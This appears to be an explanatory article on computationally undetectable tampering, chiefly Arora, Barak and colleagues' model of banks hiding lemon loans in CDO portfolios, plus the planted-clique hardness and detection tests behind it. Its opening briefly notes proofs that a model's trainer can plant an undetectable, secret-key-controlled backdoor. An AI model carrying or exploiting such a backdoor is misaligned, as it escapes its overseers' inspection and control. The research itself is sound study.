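# Computationally undetectable tampering in financial derivatives and machine learning models

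## What it means for tampering to be infeasible to detect

Tampering is computationally undetectable when nobody can discover the deliberate change with a feasible amount of computing, even if they can inspect the whole object. Researchers have studied it mainly in financial derivatives and machine learning models. In 2009, four Princeton researchers showed how a seller could hide bad assets in a portfolio of derivatives. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that whoever trains a machine learning model can leave a backdoor in it, a hidden property that lets the holder of a secret key control the model's output. Both lines of work rely on computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require.

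### A contract that only its writer can price

Multiplying 7019 by 5683 takes a minute with pen and paper and gives 39888977. Finding the two factors of 39888977 by hand takes much longer, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) used this gap to design a derivative, a contract whose payments depend on some outside event or asset. Their contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, equals the last digit of one of that number's factors.

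The small number, 39888977, can stand in for the large one. Its prime factors end in 9 and 3, so the contract would pay if unemployment rounded to 9% or 3%. An outsider who sees that the number ends in 7 can work out that the factors end either in 3 and 9 or in 1 and 7, but can't easily tell which. If unemployment is near 3%, the contract is worth a lot in the first case and almost nothing in the second. The contract's writer, who chose the factors before multiplying them, needs only a forecast of unemployment to set a price, but a buyer also needs the factors.

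Arora and colleagues acknowledge that nobody trades such a contract, but it isolates an unusual kind of secret. The buyer of an ordinary bad product lacks a fact, whereas this buyer has all 1,000 digits, which completely determine the factors, and lacks only the computation needed to find them.

Factoring a 1,000-digit number remains infeasible. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model, Claude, and idle processors to factor a 270-digit number, as Ivezic reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). That record needed no new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). By the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the fastest known method on ordinary computers, 1,000 digits would take around 10¹⁸ times as much work as 270. Keys of about 617 digits, a common size in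 encryption, also remain secure, as Kovacs noted in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026). A large quantum computer could factor quickly with Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one. Unconfirmed rumours of a fast method for ordinary computers circulated in late November 2026.

### Efficient computation and hardness assumptions

Complexity theorists separate feasible from infeasible computations by how fast the number of steps grows as the input gets longer. An algorithm is efficient, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

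A statement about how an algorithm's running time grows can mislead at any particular input size. An extreme case arose in October 2026 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption theorists had long used. It holds that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2 to the power cn steps to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of simple logical conditions, called clauses. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, and a second refutation followed in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, calls the hypothesis "toast". Yet in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm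 is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, and the refutations made no practical problem easier.

Nobody has proved that factoring can't be done efficiently. A proof would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most results about undetectable tampering therefore depend on a hardness assumption, an unproved but tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. They show that anyone who could detect the tampering could also solve that problem.

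The evidence that a problem is hard varies in strength and can change within a week. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm for two versions of "learning with errors", the problem of recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. These versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that they can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, while the unstructured problem remains unbroken. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers, adds that at the sizes now in use the new attack requires vastly more computation than older ones, which are themselves far from feasible. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers. Whether learning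 with errors is hard therefore depends on the version, the kind of computer, and the size of the problem.

### Why some hard cases are not enough

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so the hard instances of an NP-hard problem may be so rare that nobody ever encounters one.

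Three-colouring a graph shows how wide that gap can be. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are linked, and a three-colouring gives each node one of three colours so that no linked pair shares a colour. Deciding whether a graph has a three-colouring is NP-hard. But if a fair coin toss decides whether to link each pair among 100 nodes, the graph contains on average about 61,000 sets of four nodes that are all linked to each other. A single such set rules out a three-colouring, so it is almost always quick to show that a random graph of this kind doesn't have one.

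Someone who wants to hide tampering needs average-case hardness, which means that every efficient algorithm must fail, except with small probability, on an instance drawn at random from a stated distribution. Evidence for this is harder to find than evidence for worst-case hardness. The usual way to show that one problem is as hard as another is a reduction, which efficiently translates instances of one into instances of the other. For average-case hardness, the reduction must also map one problem's probability distribution onto the other's. Bresler and Jiang note in *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) that such reductions are notoriously delicate.

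### Planted structures and a guessing game

The hard problems behind hidden tampering tend to involve two random objects of the same kind, one honest and one with a structure hidden inside it by a planter, who knows where it is. In the planted dense subgraph problem, as Bresler and Jiang describe it, the planter starts with a random graph on n nodes in which each pair has a link with probability q. The planter then chooses k of the nodes at random and redraws the links among them with a higher probability p. If p = 1, every pair in the group has a link, and the group is a planted clique.

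Detection can be described as a game in which a referee tosses a fair coin. On heads the referee draws an honest graph with q = 1/2, and on tails the referee draws one and plants a clique in it. The player sees the graph and guesses how the coin landed. Blind guessing wins half the time, so theorists write the player's chance of success as 1/2 + ε and call ε the advantage.

Take 1,000 nodes and a planted clique of 20. The clique adds about 95 links to the graph, since half of its 190 pairs would have had a link anyway. The total number of links in an honest graph is about 250,000, with a standard deviation of about 353. A player who counts links and guesses "planted" when the total is on the high side wins about 55% of the time, an advantage of 0.05. A player with unlimited computing does far better. The chance that an honest graph contains any clique of 20 is about 2 in 10¹⁶, so this player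 searches every set of 20 nodes and is practically never wrong. (Good clique-finding programs can in fact cope with a random graph of 1,000 nodes. The example illustrates the quantities and would make a poor hiding place.)

The two players correspond to two meanings of "indistinguishable". Let Δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one event. No player can win with probability above 1/2 + Δ/2. The sources are statistically indistinguishable when Δ is negligible, and more computing power does not help. They are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient player's advantage is negligible, even if Δ is large. For honest and planted graphs, Δ is close to 1, its maximum, and how well an efficient player can tell them apart is an open question.

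Theorists believe that such a player can do little better than guess if the clique is small enough. The planted clique conjecture covers cliques whose size grows like n to some power below 1/2. As Bresler and Jiang state it, any efficient test has false alarm and miss rates that add up to at least 1 in the limit. When a fair coin decides whether a clique is planted, the player's error rate is half that sum, so the success rate is at most 1/2 plus an amount that vanishes as n grows. Cryptographers usually set a stricter requirement, that this amount shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

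Efficient algorithms can find planted cliques of around √n nodes or more. No efficient algorithm is known for cliques well below that size, despite decades of attempts, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026). Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithm fail there. This is decent evidence that the problem is hard, though an algorithm outside those families could still succeed. An exhaustive search takes about n to the power log n steps, because it can stop at groups slightly larger than the cliques that chance would produce. That is more than any fixed power of n but far fewer than 2ⁿ. Planting a structure does not by itself make it hard to find. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) points to certain planted trees and paths that efficient algorithms recover almost whenever recovery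 is possible.

### Four questions about tampering

Asking whether tampering is "detectable" can mean asking any of four things: whether it occurred, where it is, whether someone could remove it without finding it, and whether anyone could prove that there is none. The answers can differ for the same object.

A graph of a million nodes might contain a hidden group of 10,000 in which each pair is linked with probability 52%, against 50% for all other pairs. The group adds about a million links on average, and the total has a standard deviation of about 354,000, so counting links correctly determines whether a group is present about 92% of the time. The count doesn't show where the group is, and its members are hard to pick out individually because each has only about 200 extra links on average, while the standard deviation for a single node is about 500. In general, for a graph of n nodes with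 link probability p inside a group of k nodes and q elsewhere, counting detects a group of more than about √n nodes once k⁴(p − q)²/(n²q(1 − q)) is large. Locating the group seems to require a much stronger signal, with k²(p − q)²/(nq(1 − q)) not small. Bresler and Jiang derived part of this gap from a slightly strengthened planted clique conjecture, and *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) studies the same range of group sizes. Planted cliques have no such gap, because an efficient way to detect them yields an efficient way to locate them.

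Tampering can sometimes be removed even when it cannot be detected or located. Suppose a buyer of pooled assets could randomly reassign the assets among the pools. This would undo any deliberate packing of bad assets into chosen pools, though the buyer would never learn whether there had been any. Random reassignment also destroys anything useful in the original arrangement, which matters little for a pool of mortgages but would be a serious problem for the weights of a trained model.

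Someone can prove that a graph contains a clique of 20 by listing the 20 nodes, and anyone can then check that all 190 pairs are connected. Such a list is a witness, a short piece of evidence that makes a claim quick to check. An employee who knew where a seller had hidden the bad assets could use one to convince a court. But there is no obvious witness for the claim that a graph has no such clique. Proving it directly means checking every set of 20 nodes, and a graph of 1,000 nodes has about 3 × 10⁴¹ of them.

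In complexity theory, NP contains the yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short witness, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that for some questions in NP, no system of short proofs covers every "no". Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials by arithmetic, in November 2026, but that proving P ≠ NP itself still needs new methods.

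NP ≠ coNP is again a worst-case statement. It makes short proofs that an honest random graph has no dense group unlikely, but does not rule them out. Bresler and Jiang consider a closer case, in which a test must flag every graph with a dense group and still clear most honest ones. Under their strengthened conjecture, no efficient test can do this at some signal strengths where counting links easily detects planting. This also hurts honest sellers, who cannot prove that their products are unrigged, as *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary on the work of Arora and colleagues, points out.

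### Lemons, pools and tranches

Economists had long known that hidden knowledge can spoil a market. The standard account is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", which Arora and colleagues retell in a 2011 article, also titled *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*. In their example, a working used car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, but one car in five is a lemon, worth nothing, and only its seller knows. A random car is worth $800 on average, so buyers offer that much. Owners of good cars refuse and leave, which raises the share of lemons until nobody buys. Trade survives if a seller needs cash badly enough to value a good car at $200 less than the buyer does. Warranties and repair records also help, because they let owners show that a car is good.

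Pooling is another remedy. In the commentary's example, a seller with 100 such cars sells the right to use up to 80 of them for about $80,000. The chance that at least 80 cars work is only about 56%, not "highly likely" as the commentary states. But shortfalls are small and the buyer gets about 78 working cars on average, so the price is nearly right. Knowing which cars are lemons gives the seller little advantage when all 100 go into the same deal.

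A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, divides the income from a pool of loans into claims called tranches. In the 2011 article's example, a bank pools 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. Each mortgage has an independent 10% chance of default, so the pool's expected income is $90 million. The senior tranche receives the first $80 million and the junior tranche receives the rest. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 mortgages default, which has a probability below 1 in 1,000.

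Suppose the bank knows the default rate and the buyer knows only that it lies between 10% and 15%. The chance of full payment on the senior tranche is roughly 99.9% at the 10% rate and about 93% at 15%. The article mistakenly gives the 99.9% figure for the higher rate too, but its argument still holds, because at 15% the senior tranche loses only about $150,000 on average out of $80 million. The junior tranche's expected value falls from about $10 million to about $5 million. Nearly all of the buyer's uncertainty is therefore about the junior tranche, which the bank can keep.

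By keeping the junior tranche, a bank can also signal to buyers that its mortgages are good. A cautious buyer pays $85 million for the whole portfolio, as if the default rate were 15%. A bank that knows the rate is 15% is happy to sell everything at that price. A bank that knows the rate is 10% would give up $5 million by doing so, so it does better to sell the senior tranche for close to $80 million and keep the rest. This example assumes that all the bank's mortgages go into a single pool. A bank with thousands of loans and hundreds of pools also chooses which loans go into each pool.

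## Hiding bad assets in a portfolio of derivatives, 2009 to 2011

Before 2009, economists had a good theoretical reason to think that derivatives protect buyers from better-informed sellers. In *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities* (1997, final version 2005), DeMarzo studied a financial intermediary that knows more than investors about the assets it holds and would rather have cash.

Each asset in DeMarzo's model pays X + Z, where the intermediary knows X in advance but nobody knows Z. The intermediary wants to sell because it values a future dollar at only δ dollars, where δ < 1. But, like the bank that kept its junior tranche, it can signal quality only by keeping part of what it owns. If x₀ is the lowest value that investors consider possible, the owner of an asset worth x sells a fraction (x/x₀)^(−1/(1−δ)) of it. With δ = 0.9, the owner of an asset worth 10% more than x₀ sells only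 39% of it.

DeMarzo proved that an informed seller does better selling assets individually than in a pool without tranches, because pooling removes the choice of how much of each asset to keep. Adding tranches makes pooling the better choice if the pool is large and the unknown risks Z are independent. The risks then average out, so the seller can create a senior tranche that almost always pays in full, regardless of the seller's private information, and can sell all of it. If every asset carries the same unknown risk and has the same worst case, the risks don't average out and pooling doesn't help.

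Some cost remains even in a very large pool, because the senior tranche can safely promise only about x₀ per asset, and the intermediary must keep whatever its assets are worth above that. Still, what the seller knows hardly matters to someone who buys the senior tranche. In 2009, Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge asked whether buyers are still protected in this way when a seller issues many CDOs at once.

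### A bank with many pools

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes a bank whose loans fall into N classes, with C loans in each. A class might contain loans made in New Jersey to borrowers with credit scores in a certain range. In a good class, each loan pays 1/C with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, so the class is worth 1/2 on average. In a lemon class, every loan defaults. The number of lemon classes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2n. The buyer knows all of this, but only the bank knows which classes are lemons.

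The bank sells M derivatives. Each one depends on a pool of D loans from D different classes, and every loan goes into exactly one pool, so MD = NC. Because the bank can't hold any loans back and everyone can see what is in each pool, it can use its secret only to decide which loans go where. Real markets are less transparent, which makes tampering harder for buyers to detect, so assuming transparency strengthens a result about what they can't detect.

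Arora and colleagues' first draft, released in October 2009, used individual assets instead of classes and let one asset back several derivatives. Zuckerman (2010) points out in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* that such sharing is common when the underlying assets are credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, but not when they are mortgages. Using classes avoids this problem because two loans from the same class can replace one shared asset.

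The simplest derivative in the model is a "binary" CDO. It pays a fixed amount V if at most (D + b)/2 of the loans in its pool default, and nothing otherwise. Here b sets the safety margin. V equals (D − b)/(2D) × N/M, which is what the surviving loans yield when defaults are at the limit. The bank can therefore pay V from the pool whenever it is due, and it keeps the rest.

### How few lemons it takes

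Suppose a pool has 10,000 loans, each with an independent 1/2 chance of default. (The rate is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) On average 5,000 loans default, with a standard deviation of 50. If the derivative stops paying above 5,150 defaults, three standard deviations above the average, the chance that it stops paying is about 0.13%.

If lemons replace 600 of the loans (6% of the pool), all 600 default, along with about half of the other 9,400. The average number of defaults rises to 5,300, and the derivative fails about 99.9% of the time.

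The lemons have such a large effect because the number of defaults normally varies by only about √D, a small fraction of a large pool. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which n voters each toss a coin. If about √n of them instead agree to vote the same way, they have a good chance of deciding the result.

The bank gains what the buyer loses. In a typical pool without lemons, 5,000 loans pay, and the bank passes on the equivalent of 4,850. In the rigged pool, about 4,700 loans pay, and the bank usually owes nothing.

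Concentrating the lemons in a few pools makes far more derivatives fail than spreading them evenly. Suppose a bank fills 1,000 such pools from 600,000 classes of about 17 loans each, and 600 of the classes are lemons, which makes about 10,000 lemon loans. If the bank spreads them evenly, ten to a pool, then on average 1.8 of the 1,000 derivatives fail, compared with 1.3 if there were no lemons. If it puts 600 lemon loans into each of 16 pools, about 17 derivatives fail.

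The bank could use fewer than 600 lemons per pool. A few lemons barely change the chance that a pool's derivative fails, and once failure is almost certain, adding more has no further effect. The bank therefore does best to either leave a pool alone or add enough lemons to make its derivative likely to fail. In this example, the damage per lemon is greatest at about 410 lemons, when the derivative fails about 87% of the time.

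A buyer could detect the tampering in this example. The 16 rigged pools all draw on the same 600 lemon classes. Two rigged pools have about 750 classes in common, whereas two honest ones have about 167, and a buyer could compare every pair of pools in moments. To hide the tampering, a bank would have to draw on a much larger set of lemon classes, so that the rigged pools don't resemble each other. Even then, the claim that buyers can't detect it is asymptotic, so it may not hold for 1,000 pools of 10,000 loans.

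### The booby trap as a dense subgraph

The portfolio can be drawn as a bipartite graph, which has two rows of nodes and links only between the rows. The top row has a node for each of the M derivatives, the bottom row has a node for each of the N classes, and a link joins each derivative to every class in its pool. A booby trap is a set of m derivatives with more links to the lemon classes than chance would produce. Together, these derivatives and the lemon classes form a dense subgraph, so searching for a booby trap is a bipartite version of the planted dense subgraph problem.

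Arora and colleagues define two ways to generate the graph. In the honest one, R, each derivative gets D links to randomly chosen classes. In the rigged one, P, a random set of m derivatives forms the trap. Each of these gets D − d random links and d links to classes drawn at random from a hidden set of 2n lemons. The other derivatives get slightly fewer links to the lemons, because otherwise a buyer could detect the trap by counting how often each class appears.

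The densest subgraph assumption states that no efficient algorithm can distinguish R from P with any fixed advantage ε > 0 as the portfolio grows, provided that the following conditions hold. (The notation f = o(g) means that f becomes negligible compared with g.)

- N = o(MD), so the number of loans in each class keeps growing.
- (md²/n)² = o(MD²/N).
- n is at least of order N^(1/2 + c), and m at least of order M^(1/2 + c), for some constant c > 0.
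- d is no larger than about √D, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Two of these conditions each defeat a simple test that a buyer might try. The first test is to compare derivatives in pairs, as in the example above. The trap gives two rigged derivatives about d²/(2n) extra classes in common, but the number they share varies by chance by about D/√N. If d is close to √D, the extra overlap is too small to stand out from this variation when n is well above √N, as the third condition requires. The second test is to count, across the whole portfolio, how often two derivatives have two classes in common. A trap with m rigged derivatives raises this count by roughly (md²/n)², while chance moves it by about MD²/N. The second condition keeps the trap's effect smaller than the chance variation. When d is near √D, it also limits m to at most about n√(M/N).

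The October 2009 draft listed only the first two conditions. The paper acknowledges that even the longer version is close to the strongest assumption that the known algorithms allowed. A better algorithm would therefore shrink the traps that a bank could hide. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had already proposed a related problem, with smaller hidden groups, as a basis for encryption. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) reports that for ordinary planted dense subgraphs, a broad family of algorithms based on low-degree polynomials has the same limits as the best known methods.

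CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a 2009 post on a Princeton technology policy blog, explained the result by saying that finding the densest subgraph is NP-complete. Barak replied in a comment that the paper instead relies on average-case hardness, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that, if true, applies to exactly the portfolios the bank would construct.

A buyer with unlimited computing power can check every set of 2n classes to see whether any m derivatives contain too many of them. Arora and colleagues prove that a random graph almost never contains a dense group when md is much larger than n and the group is denser than average by at least a small power of N + M. If the search finds nothing, the buyer knows there is no large trap, even without learning which classes are lemons.

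Small traps are unavoidable, however. Choosing d classes from each of any 2n/d derivatives gives at most 2n classes, and each of those derivatives has d links to them. If those classes happened to be the lemons, the derivatives would be at risk. So even an honest random layout has room for a trap of about 2n/d derivatives, and checking cannot remove it.

### Measuring the damage

Let F be the total payoff of the portfolio, which depends on the layout of the pools and on which loans default. Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost as

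Δ(F) = E[F with no lemons] − min over S of E[F when the classes in S are lemons],

where E stands for the expected value and S can be any set of 2n classes. The layout stays fixed while S varies, so the minimum describes a bank that has fitted its lemons into the layout in the way that is worst for the buyer. The lemon cost is then the amount that a seller with no lemons would lose by accepting the price of a buyer who fears the worst.

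Zuckerman divides this cost into the loss that the buyer would suffer even if the lemons landed at random and the extra loss from dishonest placement. Only the extra loss involves tampering, and Zuckerman proposes to remove it by requiring a fixed layout that provably contains no dense groups.

The cost of complexity measures how much worse off a buyer is for being limited to efficient computation:

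CoC = max over P of E[Δ(F) for F drawn from P] − E[Δ(F) for F drawn from R].

Here P ranges over all the ways of generating a portfolio that an efficient buyer can't tell apart from the honest R, meaning that the buyer's estimates of the expected payoff under P and R differ by less than some small ε.

If the bank sells its loans without derivatives, the lemon cost is n for any buyer, because 2n classes worth 1/2 each become worthless. The table gives the corresponding costs for derivatives, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. "Bounded" means that the buyer is limited to efficient computation.

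| What the bank sells | Unbounded buyer | Bounded buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without derivatives | n | n |
| Binary CDOs | n × N/(M√D), far below n | n√(N/M), far above n |
| Tranched CDOs | n × N/(MD) | n√(N/(MD)) |
| Binary CDO-squared | close to 0 | N/4 |
| Tranched CDO-squared | close to 0 | n√(N/(MD)) |

The entries for binary CDOs follow from the sizes of the traps. Each rigged derivative loses nearly all of its payoff V, which is about N/(2M). An unbounded buyer can rule out everything except the unavoidable traps of about n/√D derivatives, so its cost is on the order of nN/(M√D). A bounded buyer may miss a trap of about n√(M/N) derivatives, which costs about n√(N/M). When N is much larger than M but much smaller than M√D, the cost is far below n for the unbounded buyer and far above n for the bounded buyer.

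The cost can exceed n, the total value the lemon classes would have had if they were good, because the payoff is binary. In the pool of 10,000 loans, 600 lemons destroy loan income worth 300 loans on average but cancel a payment worth 4,850, and the bank keeps the difference.

These entries hold only if the safety margin also grows with the pool. With a fixed margin of three standard deviations, lemons cost about 0.43n when D is 10,000, even if the bank doesn't tamper and spreads them perfectly evenly. This cost grows like √D and passes n when D is a little over 50,000. To make it negligible, Arora and colleagues let b grow like √(D log D).

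### Where the asymptotic claim starts to apply

Arora and colleagues write that the constants in their analysis are reasonable and that most of the effects are already significant when the sizes are in the thousands. For the pool of 10,000 loans, this seems not to hold for the most striking claim, that a hidden trap can cost more than all the lemons are worth. If each rigged pool has 600 extra lemons, then d = 6√D and d² = 36D. Read as a plain inequality, the second condition of the assumption then allows at most n√(M/N)/36 rigged derivatives, which cost the buyer about n√(N/M)/72. That exceeds n only if there are more than 5,000 times as many classes as derivatives. But the cost to an unbounded buyer is low only if the same ratio is well below √D, which is 100. The exact figures depend on how literally one takes the condition, but at this pool size the two requirements are far from compatible.

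The more modest claim, that a buyer with limited computing power does worse than one with unlimited computing power, is better supported. On the same reading, the largest hidden trap is about √C/12 times as large as the largest unavoidable one, where C is the number of loans in a class. The hidden trap is therefore larger once classes have more than about 144 loans, and the ratio grows slowly from there.

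### Tranches and CDOs made of CDOs

Most real CDOs are tranched and don't lose their whole payoff at a threshold. If 5,300 of the 10,000 loans default, the senior tranche pays the equivalent of 4,700 loans instead of the full 4,850, whereas the binary version would pay nothing.

One more default can therefore cost the buyers of senior tranches at most the value of one loan, and the lemon cost can never exceed n. Since MD/N = C, the table's entries for tranched CDOs are n/C for an unbounded buyer and n/√C for a bounded one. With 100 loans in each class, those are 1% and 10% of n, ignoring constant factors. The bounded buyer does worse, but both do better than they would without derivatives. In this model, ordinary tranched CDOs therefore reduce the lemons problem, though by less than the earlier theory predicted, which doesn't support the claim that derivatives amplify it.

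Arora and colleagues defend the binary case as an approximation of how real securities behave. Even a small loss on a supposedly safe security can lead to a rating downgrade, a sudden fall in price, or a lawsuit, so its value to the holder can drop sharply once losses begin. How well the approximation fits a particular security depends on the contract and the holder.

The danger returns with a CDO-squared, a CDO whose underlying assets are themselves CDOs. The binary version in the model pools all M binary CDOs and pays N/4 if fewer than T of them fail, and nothing otherwise. The bank sets T halfway between the expected number of failures in an honest portfolio and the expected number in a rigged one. In a large portfolio the actual number of failures stays close to its expected value, so the honest product almost always pays and the rigged one almost never does. An unbounded buyer can make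 sure of getting the honest product, so its lemon cost is close to zero. A bounded buyer can't, and stands to lose nearly the entire N/4, which is half of what all the loans would be worth with no lemons among them.

The tranched CDO-squared shows a similar but smaller contrast between the two buyers' costs. The bounded buyer's cost is about the same as for a portfolio of tranched CDOs, while the unbounded buyer's cost falls almost to zero.

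The paper's sample setting for the CDO-squared is M = N^0.8, D = N^0.3, n = N^0.8, m = N^0.7 and d = 6√D. The trap then needs md = 6N^0.85 lemon loans, and the bank has 2N^0.9 of them. That is enough only if N is greater than 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion classes, which is impractical. The setting also breaks the second condition of the densest subgraph assumption, because (md²/n)² is 1,296 times MD²/N, however large N becomes. A smaller m would satisfy the condition without changing the theorem.

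The table also gives a way to rank derivatives by complexity. Brunnermeier and Oehmke had asked how to do this, and had noted that counting the layers between a security and the underlying assets gives odd results, since ordinary shares in an investment bank that owns CDO-squareds would rank among the most complex securities. Arora and colleagues propose ranking by the lemon cost due to complexity, which puts CDO-squareds above CDOs, as traders would expect, and binary CDOs above tranched ones.

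### When buyers expect a trap

The bank profits when the buyer pays the price of an honest portfolio. But a buyer who has read the theorem knows the portfolio might have been tampered with and can offer less. Sellers who have few lemons but can't prove it are then paid less.

Arora and colleagues use DeMarzo's signalling model again to work this out. They rescale the payoffs so that each good class is worth 1, and set δ = 0.9 and n = 0.1N. In their example, the seller has n lemon classes, so the loans are worth 0.9N, but buyers know only that they are worth at least 0.8N. The utility loss is how much worse off the seller is than if it had sold everything at its true value. A seller who sold nothing would lose 0.09N.

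Without derivatives, the seller signals quality by selling only 31% of the loans and loses 6.23% of N. If the seller could put all the loans into a single CDO, it could sell a senior tranche worth 0.8N in full and would lose only 1%.

With many binary CDOs, the outcome depends on what the buyers can compute. Buyers with unlimited computing power can check that there is no large trap, so they have little doubt about the portfolio's value, which the paper assumes is between 0.75N and 0.76N. The seller can then sell about 88% of the portfolio and loses 2.34% of N. Buyers with limited computing power have to allow for a trap, and the paper assumes a range of 0.6N to 0.8N for them. The seller then sells less than 6% of the portfolio and, by the paper's figures, loses 8.54% of N, which is worse than with no derivatives and nearly as bad as selling nothing.

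These percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size, because the theorems don't supply the ranges of values used to calculate them. With bounded buyers, the derivatives would do better than selling the loans directly if the worst case were above about 0.72N and the top of the range were still 0.8N. The calculation also places this seller, who has half the maximum number of lemons, at the top of each range. Placing the seller in the middle reduces the loss with bounded buyers to 7.5%, still more than the 6.23% without derivatives.

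The example also assumes that all M derivatives have the same structure and that the seller keeps the same fraction of each. Without this assumption, the seller might find a cleverer signal. Arora and colleagues conjecture that treating all the derivatives alike is the seller's best strategy, but they have not proved it. They check two alternatives and find that neither makes the seller better off. In one, the seller puts all the lemons in a separate portfolio and gives it away to show good faith. In the other, the seller splits the derivatives into two equal halves and keeps a different fraction of each.

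The model also covers only a single sale, so it leaves out the seller's reputation. In slides for a January 2010 talk on *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora, Barak and colleagues respond to the objection that a bank that cheats its customers would ruin its reputation. They grant that reputation can solve any lemons problem, including this one, and claim only that the problem arises in every equilibrium of a game like DeMarzo's. They also doubt that reputation was enough in practice, and quote Alan Greenspan's 2008 admission that he had been wrong to expect banks' self-interest to protect their own shareholders. Reputation works best when customers can find out afterwards that they were cheated, and the paper argues that in some versions of the model they couldn't prove it even after the losses.

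## Tests of the derivatives result and answers to it, 2010 to 2026

Whether a bank can hide a booby trap depends on the best test a buyer could run. In the appendix to *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora and colleagues examined four kinds of test and set limits on the trap so that all four would fail. Each test uses the graph that links M derivatives, each containing D loans, to N loan classes. Up to 2n classes are lemons, and the trap consists of m derivatives with d links each to lemon classes.

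### Four tests for a hidden trap

Arora and colleagues thought that their sample setting for the CDO-squared was difficult for the algorithms of the time. It has ten billion classes and 100 million derivatives of 1,000 loans each. Ten million of the derivatives are rigged, and each of those contains about 190 lemons.

The simplest test compares derivatives two at a time. In this portfolio, about 1 in 10,000 pairs of honest derivatives share a class, compared with 2 or 3 in 10,000 pairs of rigged ones, so no single pair can reveal the bank's tampering. The total number of shared classes over all pairs doesn't reveal it either, because every class has the same number of loans and the total is therefore the same however the bank arranges them.

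Counting the pairs of derivatives that share two classes works much better. Two derivatives and two classes they share form a closed loop of four links, called a four-cycle. An honest portfolio of this size has about 25 million four-cycles, with a standard deviation of about 5,000. The trap adds more than 600,000, so the buyer would easily catch the bank.

This setting breaks the condition of the densest subgraph assumption that is meant to defeat four-cycle counts. Both sides of that condition grow as N^0.4, so the trap lies at the edge of the region that Arora and colleagues assumed to be hard, but on the wrong side. (Their formula for the chance variation omits its largest term in a portfolio this sparse, which makes the test look even more powerful.)

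A smaller trap would satisfy the condition with enough classes. But even a trap of N^0.65 derivatives instead of N^0.7, only three times the size of the traps that every honest portfolio contains, would need more than about 10²² classes to keep its extra four-cycles within one standard deviation. This doesn't refute the densest subgraph assumption, which allows other settings, but the example doesn't illustrate the assumption at any realistic size.

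The third test uses semidefinite programming, an optimisation method, to efficiently compute an upper limit on the number of links between any m derivatives and any n classes. For an honest portfolio the limit is around √(Dmn). A trap has md such links, so the test detects it if md exceeds that limit. With d near √D, this happens only when the rigged derivatives outnumber the lemon classes, which the bank can avoid. The test still gives buyers some protection, because a low limit proves that the portfolio contains no trap above a certain size.

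The last test uses log-density, the logarithm of the average number of links per node divided by the logarithm of the number of nodes. An algorithm by Bhaskara, Charikar and others finds a planted group if its log-density is higher than that of the whole graph. The algorithm doesn't directly apply to graphs with two rows of nodes, but Arora and colleagues still kept the log-density of their planted groups below that of the whole graph. In their example, ignoring constants, the log-density is about 0.21 for the rigged derivatives and 0.38 for all derivatives.

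A buyer needs to see the whole portfolio to run any of these tests. Semidefinite programming is also slow on large inputs, even though it counts as efficient in theory.

### What researchers have since learned about planted dense subgraphs

Researchers have since studied whole families of tests at once. Let each possible link be a variable that equals 1 if the link is present and 0 if not. The number of links is then a polynomial of degree 1 in these variables. The number of four-cycles is a polynomial of degree 4, because each cycle is a product of four variables. The advantage of a polynomial f is

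|E[f when planted] − E[f when honest]| ÷ (standard deviation of f when honest).

If the advantage stays bounded for every polynomial up to a degree somewhat above log n, where n is now the number of nodes, researchers usually take this as evidence that no efficient test is reliable.

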